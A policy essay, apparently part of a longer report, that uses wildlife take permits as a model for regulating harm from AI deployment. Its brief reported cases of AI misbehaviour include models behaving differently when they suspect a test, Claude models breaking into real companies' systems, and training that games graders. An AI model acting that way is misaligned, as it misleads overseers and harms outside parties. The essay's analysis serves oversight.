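The Service's method for wind farms shows how a declaration can deal openly with uncertainty. Eagles have their own law, the Bald and Golden Eagle Protection Act, with its own permits for incidental take, but the Service uses the same model when a habitat conservation plan covers eagles. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service predicts the number of eagles a wind farm will kill in a year as

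F = ε × λ × C

Here λ is the exposure, measured as the minutes that eagles spend flying below 200 metres, per hour and per square kilometre. C is the probability that one minute of flight in the hazardous area around the turbines ends in a collision. ε is the size of the hazard, calculated as the total hazardous area multiplied by the hours of daylight in a year.

For a hypothetical wind farm with 0.4 square kilometres of hazardous area and 4,400 hours of daylight a year, ε is 1,760. If surveyors record half a minute of eagle flight per square kilometre per hour, eagles would spend about 880 minutes a year flying in that area. At a collision probability of 0.5% per minute, the turbines would kill 4.4 eagles a year.

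Nobody knows λ or C exactly. The Service starts with a range of likely values from other wind farms and narrows it with data from the site, which produces a range of possible death tolls. In an example for golden eagles, *A collision risk model to predict avian fatalities at wind facilities* (New et al., 2015) used surveys made before construction to predict 7.48 deaths a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 19.81. The Service's practice was to permit the 80th quantile, in this case 11.0 deaths a year, which the wind farm had a 20% chance of exceeding. After two years of monitoring, the prediction fell to 4.8 and the 80th quantile to 6.3.

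The choice of quantile is a policy decision because it determines who bears the risk of an uncertain estimate. In *Updated Collision Risk Model Priors for Estimating Eagle Fatalities* (2021), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service kept the 80th quantile for golden eagles but chose the 60th for bald eagles, whose numbers were growing. Many wind companies had opposed the 80th for both species, even though it would have allowed them to kill more birds. They had to pay to offset the permitted deaths, and they objected to paying for eagles they were unlikely to kill.

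Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Permits for Incidental Take of Eagles and Eagle Nests* (2024), permits no longer state how many eagles a company may incidentally take, so a company does not break its permit by killing more than the model predicted. The Service still estimates the number, to track the total and calculate the mitigation. Its current terms for standard wind permits, *Specific Permit Conditions* (2026), let it re-estimate the deaths during the permit and then require more mitigation or shorten the permit's term.

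Many wind farms no longer need their own estimate. In places with few eagles, an operator can register for a five-year general permit, certify that it qualifies, and buy offsets according to the size of the hazard. The Service thinks more than 80% of existing turbines on land in the lower 48 states may be eligible. If staff find four dead or injured eagles of one species within the five years, the wind farm can't renew the permit. The Service acknowledges that the number found is only a minimum. The National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026) reports that the Service issued no general permits to wind farms for about a year from January 2025, then issued 34 in two weeks after industry groups sued.

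In the eagle programme, the estimate used to be a limit on harm and is now a basis for charging for it. An AI regulator could use a declaration of expected harm in either way.

### How good the declarations have been

Few habitat plans have used anything as developed as the eagle model. *The Scientific Foundations of Habitat Conservation Plans* (Harding, Crone and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 43 of the 227 plans that the agencies had approved by December 1997. Some 110 researchers at eight universities completed a detailed questionnaire on each plan and its main species, and searched the scientific literature to see what the applicants could have known. They found a good predictive model behind the take estimate for only 2 of 97 species.

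Applicants mostly used the science that existed. In 60% of the plans, the reviewers found no missing information that was both available and clearly necessary. But data on many species were scarce. The reviewers could find numerical estimates for only 10% of the species, which their abstract calls population estimates but their detailed results describe as population trends. They found a lifespan figure for 46%. For five species, nobody knew the lifespan, litter size or reproductive rate when the agencies issued the permit.

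For 42% of the species, the data and analysis were too limited to show how the predicted take would affect the population. The share of plans that did not quantify take for any species was also 42%, and another 18% of plans quantified it for only some of their species.

The plans were weakest in their predictions. The reviewers rated the account of the species' current status as sufficient or better in 64% of cases, the estimate of take in 53%, and the assessment of that take's effect in only 35%.

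Mitigation was sufficient in 46% of cases. Plans addressed habitat loss in 84% of the cases where it was a main local threat, and applicants tended to rely most on methods with a proven record. But two plans depended on relocating Utah prairie dogs, although an earlier study had found that 95% of relocated prairie dogs died.

Monitoring was sufficient in 40% of cases. It tended to be poorest for the species with the poorest estimates of take, so applicants who began with the least information were also the least likely to learn the actual take later.

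Plans were somewhat better when applicants had consulted an expert on the species or set up a scientific advisory board. The evidence for both effects is weak, and as Harding and colleagues point out, applicants with well-founded plans may be more likely to seek advice. Applicants may also ignore the advice they get. The board for the Balcones Canyonlands plan in Texas recommended a reserve of 52,610 hectares, but the final plan aimed to protect 14,164.

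The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had already replied to an earlier report from the same study. It accepted many of the recommendations but denied that it lacked adequate science for many of the plans. It complained that the researchers had assessed every plan with the same questions, whether or not they were relevant, and might have overlooked the fuller analysis in the Service's biological opinions. It also argued that lost habitat is often a better measure of take than a count of animals, because some populations rise and fall with the seasons.

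The point about habitat is partly valid. Harding and colleagues counted take as quantified only if a plan gave a number of animals or a percentage of the population, so a careful declaration in acres would apparently have failed their test. But the choice of unit doesn't affect the other 42%, the species for which the reviewers could not tell what effect the take would have. The complaint about biological opinions is weaker, since the researchers say they read those opinions.

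Applicants can also declare too much. A plan may cover species that are not yet on the federal endangered list, and a landowner gains by naming as many as possible, because the permit will already protect the project if the government later lists one of them. In 22 multispecies plans that the Service's Pacific region approved between 1994 and 2004, only 17.5% of the covered species were on the list. On average, 41% of a plan's species had not been confirmed as present on the site, and in one oil and gas plan 89% had not. Nearly two-thirds of the unconfirmed species had no conservation measures of their own.

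Listing an absent species on a permit does no damage, but if the species is there and nobody has looked, the builder may clear its best habitat and preserve its worst. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now advises that applicants who can't establish whether a species lives in the area probably can't analyse the effects on it.

An AI developer would have an incentive to list every harm it could think of, from bad legal advice to power cuts, so that the permit covered them all. A regulator could discourage this by limiting the permit to harms for which the application gave an expected rate and a specific safeguard.

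### What AI developers declare now

AI companies already publish part of what a permit application would need. When they release a model, most issue a system card, which describes how they tested it. Many of the figures are shares of test cases, such as how often the model complied with a harmful request or misbehaved in a simulated task. These figures are useful for comparing models, but testers choose difficult cases, so a model that fails 3% of them won't fail in 3% of ordinary conversations. To predict how many people the model will harm, the developer also needs to know how often similar situations come up in use.

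Some companies also publish risk reports on catastrophic dangers, mostly using words instead of numbers. Anthropic's second report, from August 2026, grades four kinds of danger. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the grades had worsened since the previous report, though neither went above "low". The grade for known chemical and biological weapons worsened because the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its automated screening.

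Anthropic had earlier graded the risk of sabotage by two of its models as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. A wildlife official who accepts acres as a surrogate must be able to tell when the project has exceeded the limit, but it is hard to think of an observation, short of a disaster, that would prove a grade of "low" wrong.

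The August report did contain one claim that an outsider could check against a number. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public position that AI had sped up research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

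METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was allowed to read the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress accelerated by AI, though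 Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

The eagle rule would have avoided much of this dispute. The central estimate was just below two, with wide uncertainty, so the 80th quantile would very probably have been above two, and Anthropic would have had to declare that higher figure.

The public also can't check METR's calculation the way it could check a habitat plan. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. An AI regulator would often hear this argument, and would need the power to see such evidence unredacted.

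Companies may rely on opinion when they lack data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's previous report, warned that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys about AI's effect on research.

### A declaration for the assistant

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's developer declares 2 dangerous replies to people in crisis per million conversations. At 1 billion conversations a week, that is 2,000 a week, or about 104,000 a year. The developer could build the estimate in the same way as the eagle model:

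D = N × q × r

N is the number of conversations a week, q is the share of them that involve a user in crisis, and r is the share of those crisis conversations in which the assistant gives a dangerous reply.

The developer can estimate q from its own records. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. At that rate, 150,000 of the assistant's users would have such a conversation each week. If they had 200,000 such conversations in total, q would be 0.02%. If 1% of those conversations included dangerous replies, D would be 2,000.

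Estimating r is harder. If the developer runs 1,000 simulated crisis conversations and finds 10 dangerous replies, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or between 1,000 and 3,700 dangerous replies a week. If the developer followed the rule for golden eagles and used the 80th quantile, it would declare about 2,700.

That margin covers only sampling error. It is valid only if the assistant treats simulated users as it treats real ones, but models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In a UK government test reported in the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may consider this and still behave as usual, and the finding doesn't concern people in crisis. But if the assistant is more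 careful when it suspects a test, the developer will declare too little harm. If the true failure rate were 3%, there would be 6,000 dangerous replies a week instead of 2,000.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may take less care with real people. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems did so after explaining away evidence that the systems were real.

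Grading real conversations with the previous version would avoid this problem. A random sample would be inefficient, because a million conversations would contain only about two dangerous replies. The developer would have to filter for crisis conversations and grade, say, 10,000 of them, which at a 1% failure rate should turn up about 100 dangerous replies. This count would leave out any crises the filter missed, and the new version might behave differently from the old one.

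Dangerous replies are themselves a surrogate for harm, since many users will ignore them, so the 2,000 replies can't be compared directly with the 1,000 conversations a week assumed earlier to do someone real harm. The developer has a good reason for not counting injuries, because it rarely learns what happens to a user afterwards. It could also set a clear standard by writing down what counts as dangerous before grading starts, since otherwise it could halve the figure by changing the definition.

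The weak point of the declaration is the link between dangerous replies and injuries. If one dangerous reply in 100 leads to an injury, the declaration amounts to 20 injuries a week, and if one in 1,000 does, it amounts to 2. A regulator that didn't know which rate was closer would be like Harding's reviewers, who often had a figure for take but could not tell how it would affect the species. The count of dangerous replies could also become a worse guide to injuries after approval if the developer trained the assistant to avoid the phrases that graders look for without making its advice safer.

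The developer would also have a reason to exaggerate. If a higher declaration had no downside, it could declare 5,000 dangerous replies a week and be almost sure of staying within its permit. Wind companies argued for lower estimates because they paid for every eagle. An AI developer would have a similar reason to keep its estimate low if its mitigation duties grew with the declared harm, and fear of bad publicity might also restrain it. The regulator would still need to set its own limit on how much harm to accept.

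### Which harms have a base rate

The developer can make the crisis estimate because it has a base rate, a record of how often the harm has happened in similar conditions. Other harms vary widely in how much of a record exists.

| Harm | Evidence before release | What the developer could declare |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies to people in crisis | Graded conversations with earlier versions | A number, with a wide margin |
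| Wrong doses of common medicines | Past answers checked against reference works | A number |
| Crimes committed with the assistant's help | Accounts the company has caught | A minimum, which may soon be out of date |
| Agents breaking into outside systems | Tests in unusual conditions | No reliable number until a large trial in ordinary use |
| Faster AI research | The company's own indicators | A rate of progress, but not the harm that follows |
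| Help with making a pathogen, or loss of control | No adequate record of comparable cases | No number |

The closest available figure for a break-in rate is about one in 23,500, from Anthropic's security tests. If 1% of the assistant's conversations, or 10 million a week, involved work on a computer, that rate would mean about 425 break-ins a week. The number in ordinary use should be far lower because those tests were attack exercises.

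To show how much lower the rate is, the developer would need to observe a great many ordinary tasks. If it observes n tasks and finds no break-in, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. To declare fewer than one break-in a week, it would need about 30 million tasks without a break-in, which is three weeks of full use. It could start by declaring a deliberately high estimate and releasing the assistant to a small share of users. It could then revise the estimate, as New and colleagues did for the wind farm after two years of monitoring.

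That approach won't work for a harm that must not happen even once. A developer would learn little from thirty million harmless conversations about what one skilled attacker could do with the assistant's help, and no developer can let a few catastrophes happen to measure how often they occur. The regulator could require evidence about the model's abilities and its safeguards, but the applicant would have no expected number of deaths to declare.

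## Setting a ceiling on permitted harm

The hypothetical assistant's developer can declare 2,000 dangerous replies a week, but the regulator still has to decide whether that is too many. To do that, it needs a harm ceiling, which is the most harm it will allow regardless of what the applicant declares.

### The survival-and-recovery standard

Under an incidental take permit, the take must not "appreciably reduce" the species' likelihood of surviving and recovering in the wild. This ceiling depends on the condition of the species and is separate from the duty to minimise and mitigate, which applies even to a project that would kill two animals out of a million. If a builder has done everything practicable and the remaining take would still push the species towards extinction, the agency must refuse the permit.

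Mitigation can help an applicant stay under the ceiling, because the agencies judge the plan as a whole. San Bruno got its permit because the Service expected the brush clearing to help the Mission Blue more than the building would harm it.

Neither the Act nor the agencies' rules attach a number to "appreciably". For a well-studied species, biologists can simulate decades of births and deaths thousands of times, with and without the project, and count how often the species dies out. If the project raises the share of simulations that end in extinction from 8% to 8.1%, officials will probably call the change negligible. They won't if it rises to 20%, and between those figures they have to use their judgement. An AI regulator could similarly refuse any deployment that appreciably worsened public safety, but developers would find it hard to predict which deployments would pass.

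### A formula for marine mammals

The Marine Mammal Protection Act, which covers whales, dolphins, seals and their relatives, does provide a number. Since 1994 it has required the wildlife agencies to calculate a "potential biological removal" for each stock, meaning a population that officials manage as a unit. This is the most animals that people can remove in a year, on top of natural deaths, while the stock still reaches or keeps a healthy size:

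PBR = N × ½R × F

N is a minimum estimate of the population, R is the fastest rate at which the stock can grow, and F is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. For a stock of 1,000 porpoises that can grow by 4% a year, with a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 animals a year.

The calculation uses half the maximum growth rate because a population grows more slowly as it fills its habitat. In the simplest model, growth per head falls in a straight line from the maximum to zero, so a stock at half its full size grows at half the maximum rate. At that size, people could take 2% of the porpoises each year and the stock would hold steady. A recovery factor below 1 leaves some of the growth for rebuilding, and officials generally use 0.1 for endangered species.

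The formula also accounts for uncertainty about the population's size. N is set low enough that the true population has about an 80% chance of exceeding it. A poor survey therefore produces a lower limit, which gives the fishing industry a reason to want better surveys. Paul Wade, a government biologist, tested the method by simulation in 1998, looking for settings that would give a badly depleted population a 95% chance of recovering to its most productive size within a century, even if the survey data were biased.

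A limit based on biology still needs someone to enforce it. The minimum population estimate for the North Atlantic right whale has been about 340 in recent years, which gives a limit of 0.7 whales a year. Fishing gear and ships have killed more than that for years. Exceeding the limit obliges the National Marine Fisheries Service to convene a team to plan reductions, but it doesn't close a fishery. In December 2022, Congress declared the existing rules for the lobster fishery sufficient until the end of 2028.

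The calculation works because animal populations can regrow. If people kill ten porpoises this year, the survivors can replace them, leaving the population no smaller than before. No regulator could accept that births make up for a user's death, so a ceiling for AI would need a basis other than population growth.

### Harm without the AI

One possible ceiling is the harm that would occur without the product. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach by requiring driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Police and insurers have counted road accidents for decades, so there is good data for the comparison.

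It is hard to tell whether the assistant reduces harm overall, because nobody can observe what its users would have done without it. Suppose that 200,000 crisis conversations a week lead to 2,000 dangerous replies. If the same people would otherwise have searched the web or asked strangers on a forum, and 1.5% of them would have met dangerous advice there, the assistant would be preventing a net 1,000 cases a week. But if half of them would have called a friend or a helpline instead, it might be causing harm overall. The developer could estimate what users would have done by giving some of them a version that refers them straight to a helpline, though that experiment would raise ethical questions.

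A net comparison also hides who is hurt. Saving two users does nothing for a stranger whose computer the assistant breaks into.

The baseline would also move as AI spread. Once most people ask a chatbot about their medicines, the baseline for a new model becomes the harm they would face using a competitor's, and each developer can point out that its model adds little to the existing danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, said in 2025 that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a regulator allowed each new model to be 5% more harmful than the last, ten releases would raise the harm by 63%.

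### A level of risk that society accepts

Other safety regulators have numbers that an AI regulator could borrow. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Below about 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the British scheme, like the wildlife permit, combines a ceiling with a duty to do better than it.

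Across the assistant's 100 million users, an annual risk of 1 in a million means 100 deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000. Few politicians would defend 10,000 deaths a year, even though the Executive has called that level of risk to each user tolerable.

The result also depends on whom the regulator counts. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 dangerous replies each week lead to a death, causing 1,040 deaths a year. Averaged over all users, the annual risk is about 1 in 96,000, which is under the upper limit. But if all those deaths are among 2 million users who go through a crisis that year, their risk is about 1 in 1,900, more than five times the limit. A ceiling on the average would let a developer harm a small vulnerable group as long as the developer had enough other customers, so the limit would have to apply to the people most at risk.

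*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, considers how to apply such numbers to frontier models. A risk threshold might, for example, forbid a model to raise the chance of a cyberattack above a certain size by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a capability the model must not have without extra safeguards. Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they concern the harm itself, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They also think regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

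The European Union largely leaves companies to set their own ceilings on harm. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what its model can do, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may go ahead only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

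Under this step, the applicant sets its own ceiling. The Commission's AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but the code contains no common figure to enforce, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply. A wildlife agency, by contrast, makes its own finding about the species, whatever the applicant argues.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A legislature could also set a numerical ceiling. Anthropic has suggested one to Congress in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the government could seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's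 controls.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would look for such risks. If they found one, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal court for an order halting the model. No other federal body could suspend a model under the framework.

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. According to Tech Times UK, critics complained that the draft lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Novara Media made a similar accusation in its headline, *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill represents proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly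 Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The body-count charge is partly unfair, because the number determines when the government may step in and doesn't authorise anyone to cause 49 deaths. Similar thresholds are also common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all the US bills then current defined catastrophe by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, and California's law already uses the same figures as Anthropic.

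But under those laws, the threshold mostly determines what a company must plan for and report, whereas in Anthropic's draft it limits the government's power to stop a model. The draft sets no ceiling on everyday harm. If the assistant's replies to people in crisis caused 1,040 deaths a year, the Commerce Department could not seek an order under the bill, because the deaths would not come from any of the three listed causes.

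The word "imminent" narrows the power further. In June, Anthropic had called for governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A 5% chance that a model will help somebody kill thousands of people within two years is surely significant, but a judge might not find it imminent. The reported terms also set no minimum probability for the 50 deaths, so two judges could interpret the same evidence differently.

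There is no scientific reason to choose 50 over 20 or 200. The same is true of many speed limits, which people accept because an elected body set them in public and can change them. A figure that a regulated company wrote into a confidential draft would need the same open debate to deserve that acceptance.

### Limiting capability instead of harm

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a ceiling on a surrogate measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman favour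 perplexity as the shared measure and call it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this figure, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

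The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his argument that surprising new abilities mainly emerge as models get better at compressing text, which amounts to predicting it. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to about 0.68–0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

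As a surrogate, perplexity shares some advantages with habitat acres. It is a single number that developers already track, and unlike a test of known dangers, it doesn't require anyone to guess which ability will appear next. It is also a better measure than the computing power used in training, which most current laws rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who points out that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Those models would fall below the training threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

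Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Faisal gives the figures:

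| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, which a ceiling needs.

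AI developers could also cheat, and more easily than a builder could understate acreage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, explains that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, limiting pretraining as a surrogate for harm could increase the harm the limit was supposed to prevent.

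Comparing companies is even harder because, as Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's even if the two were equally good. A regulator could largely solve this by choosing one secret set of texts and measuring the loss per character.

The evidence on reinforcement learning suggests that a cap would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that capability scores among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and companies under a cap would put more effort into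 the methods still allowed.

Kaplan would replace the single measure with three: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and verify the figures. These measures would be harder to game, though a capability score depends on which tests are chosen, and models may outgrow them.

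OpenAI's proposal also lacks details it would need to set a ceiling. Constantin points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Even a well-enforced capability limit would do little to reduce the assistant's everyday harm. A more capable model may well make fewer dosing errors and respond better to people in crisis, so limiting its capability could lead to more deaths. The argument for a capability limit is that other dangers, such as help with weapons and loss of control, grow with capability.

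### Many permits, each of them small

A ceiling on each permit doesn't limit the total harm. If a porpoise stock can bear ten deaths a year, twenty fisheries that each kill one would together kill twice that number, though each could truthfully call its own share minor. Potential biological removal avoids this by covering the whole stock, so deaths from all fisheries and from ships count against the same limit of ten.

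Habitat plans have no shared number of that kind. The agencies must instead judge each new project against what earlier ones have done to the species. In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), a case about dams on the Columbia River, a federal appeals court rejected an analysis that in effect considered only whether the dams made a bad situation much worse. The judges warned that a series of modest steps could take a species on a "slow slide into oblivion".

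If ten developers each had a permit for 2,000 dangerous replies a week, the public could face 20,000 a week. A regulator could cap the total and divide it among the developers. Handing out shares in order of application would favour established companies and might leave nothing for a newcomer with a safer product. An auction would favour the richest developers, but it would also give every holder a reason to cut its harm and sell its unused share.

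The regulator could limit the rate instead, to 2 dangerous replies per million conversations for everyone. That is fairer to newcomers and easier to administer, but the total would grow with use. If the assistant's traffic tripled to 3 billion conversations a week, it could give 6,000 dangerous replies and still comply. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra conversations replace, and nobody can make that comparison well. Adding a review whenever the national total passed a set figure would at least alert the regulator to the growth.

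Adding up permits also assumes that the harms are separate. Many companies build on a few frontier models, so one flaw could appear in hundreds of products in the same week. A regulator would need to count harm by underlying model as well as by product, much as officials count porpoises by stock as well as by fishery.

### Rare catastrophes

An annual limit works for harms that happen often enough for a regulator to count them. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. On average it would kill 100 people a year, but a regulator watching the death toll would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no deaths in the first ten years. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000, the regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without a disaster.

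Nuclear regulators also have to limit a rare harm before accidents show how often it happens. Engineers estimate the chance of a damaged reactor core by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 years in total, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 years. The comparison is rough because the reactors differed greatly in design, but it gives little reason to trust a similar calculation for AI, where nobody has a list of parts with known failure rates.

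The Dutch government's guideline for hazardous industrial sites makes the limit stricter as the possible death toll rises. The yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people should be below 10⁻³/N². That is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 2.5 million for Anthropic's threshold of 50, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. A rule like this would supply the probability that the draft bill lacks, but no available test could show that a frontier model's risk is that low.

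Another reason to treat irreversible harm more strictly is that a permit system relies on correcting mistakes. If monitoring finds too many deaths, officials can tighten the conditions or revoke the permit. After an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, there may be no chance to correct anything. The wildlife standard already makes this distinction by allowing the deaths of individual animals, which the population can replace, but not any appreciable increase in the chance of extinction.

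The ceiling on the number of catastrophes should be zero, but no developer could meet a ceiling of zero on their probability, because none can prove that a model will never contribute to a disaster. Refusing every model without such proof would also mean losing benefits, since a model that could help design a pathogen may also help design the vaccine.

A more workable rule would keep catastrophic harm out of the permit's numerical allowance. The regulator would list the abilities that could make a catastrophe possible, and refuse to approve a model that had one of them until the developer showed that its safeguards withstood determined attack. The regulator would still accept some risk, because tests can miss an ability or a way around a safeguard. But it could refuse a model before anyone had died, which a limit on average deaths would not allow.

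## Minimising harm and making up for the rest

A developer that could easily prevent most of its model's dangerous replies should not be free to let the model produce as many as the ceiling allows. Wildlife permits include a duty to minimise and mitigate harm, which is meant to prevent the equivalent problem.

### Avoid, minimise, offset

Environmental regulators usually want applicants to deal with harm in a fixed order. An applicant first avoids harm by leaving out whatever would cause it, for example by building on a different site. It then minimises the harm it can't avoid by changing how the project runs. Finally, it offsets the remainder by creating a matching benefit somewhere else. The Army Corps of Engineers generally follows this order when it issues permits for filling in wetlands, according to *Clean Water Act* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits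 federal agencies for Congress.

Buckeye Wind took all three steps when it wanted to build up to 100 turbines in a part of Ohio where the endangered Indiana bat spends the summer. *Union Neighbors United, Inc. v. Jewell* (2016), a ruling on the permit by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the plan. To avoid killing bats, Buckeye moved the project 8 kilometres from a place where bats had been found in 2008, and kept every turbine at least 2.9 kilometres from the trees where mothers were known to roost.

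To minimise the remaining deaths, Buckeye would turn the blades so that they slowed or stopped until the wind reached a set speed, up to 6 metres per second. This wind speed depended on the turbine's location, the season and the time of day. The turbines would have killed an estimated 6.9 to 25.4 bats a year without these restrictions, and 5.2 with them. As an offset, Buckeye would protect 217 acres of bat habitat, restore some poorer habitat and pay $200,000 towards research and conservation.

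### The maximum extent practicable

An opposition group, Union Neighbors United, sued because it thought Buckeye could do more. The Fish and Wildlife Service had compared three ways of running the turbines:

| Restriction | Bats killed a year | Electricity a year (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the blades during the autumn migration, in winds below 5 m/s | 12 | 647,726 |
| Buckeye's plan | 5.2 | 635,823 |
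| Stop every turbine from sunset to sunrise while bats are active | 0 | 491,587 |

Moving from the first option to Buckeye's plan loses about 1,750 megawatt-hours of electricity for each bat saved. Moving from Buckeye's plan to the night-time shutdown loses about 27,700 megawatt-hours for each additional bat, and the Service found that the shutdown would probably stop the wind farm from being built. Union Neighbors wanted an intermediate threshold of 6.5 metres per second. Officials did not deny that this might save bats, but declined to analyse it because they had already looked at a full shutdown.

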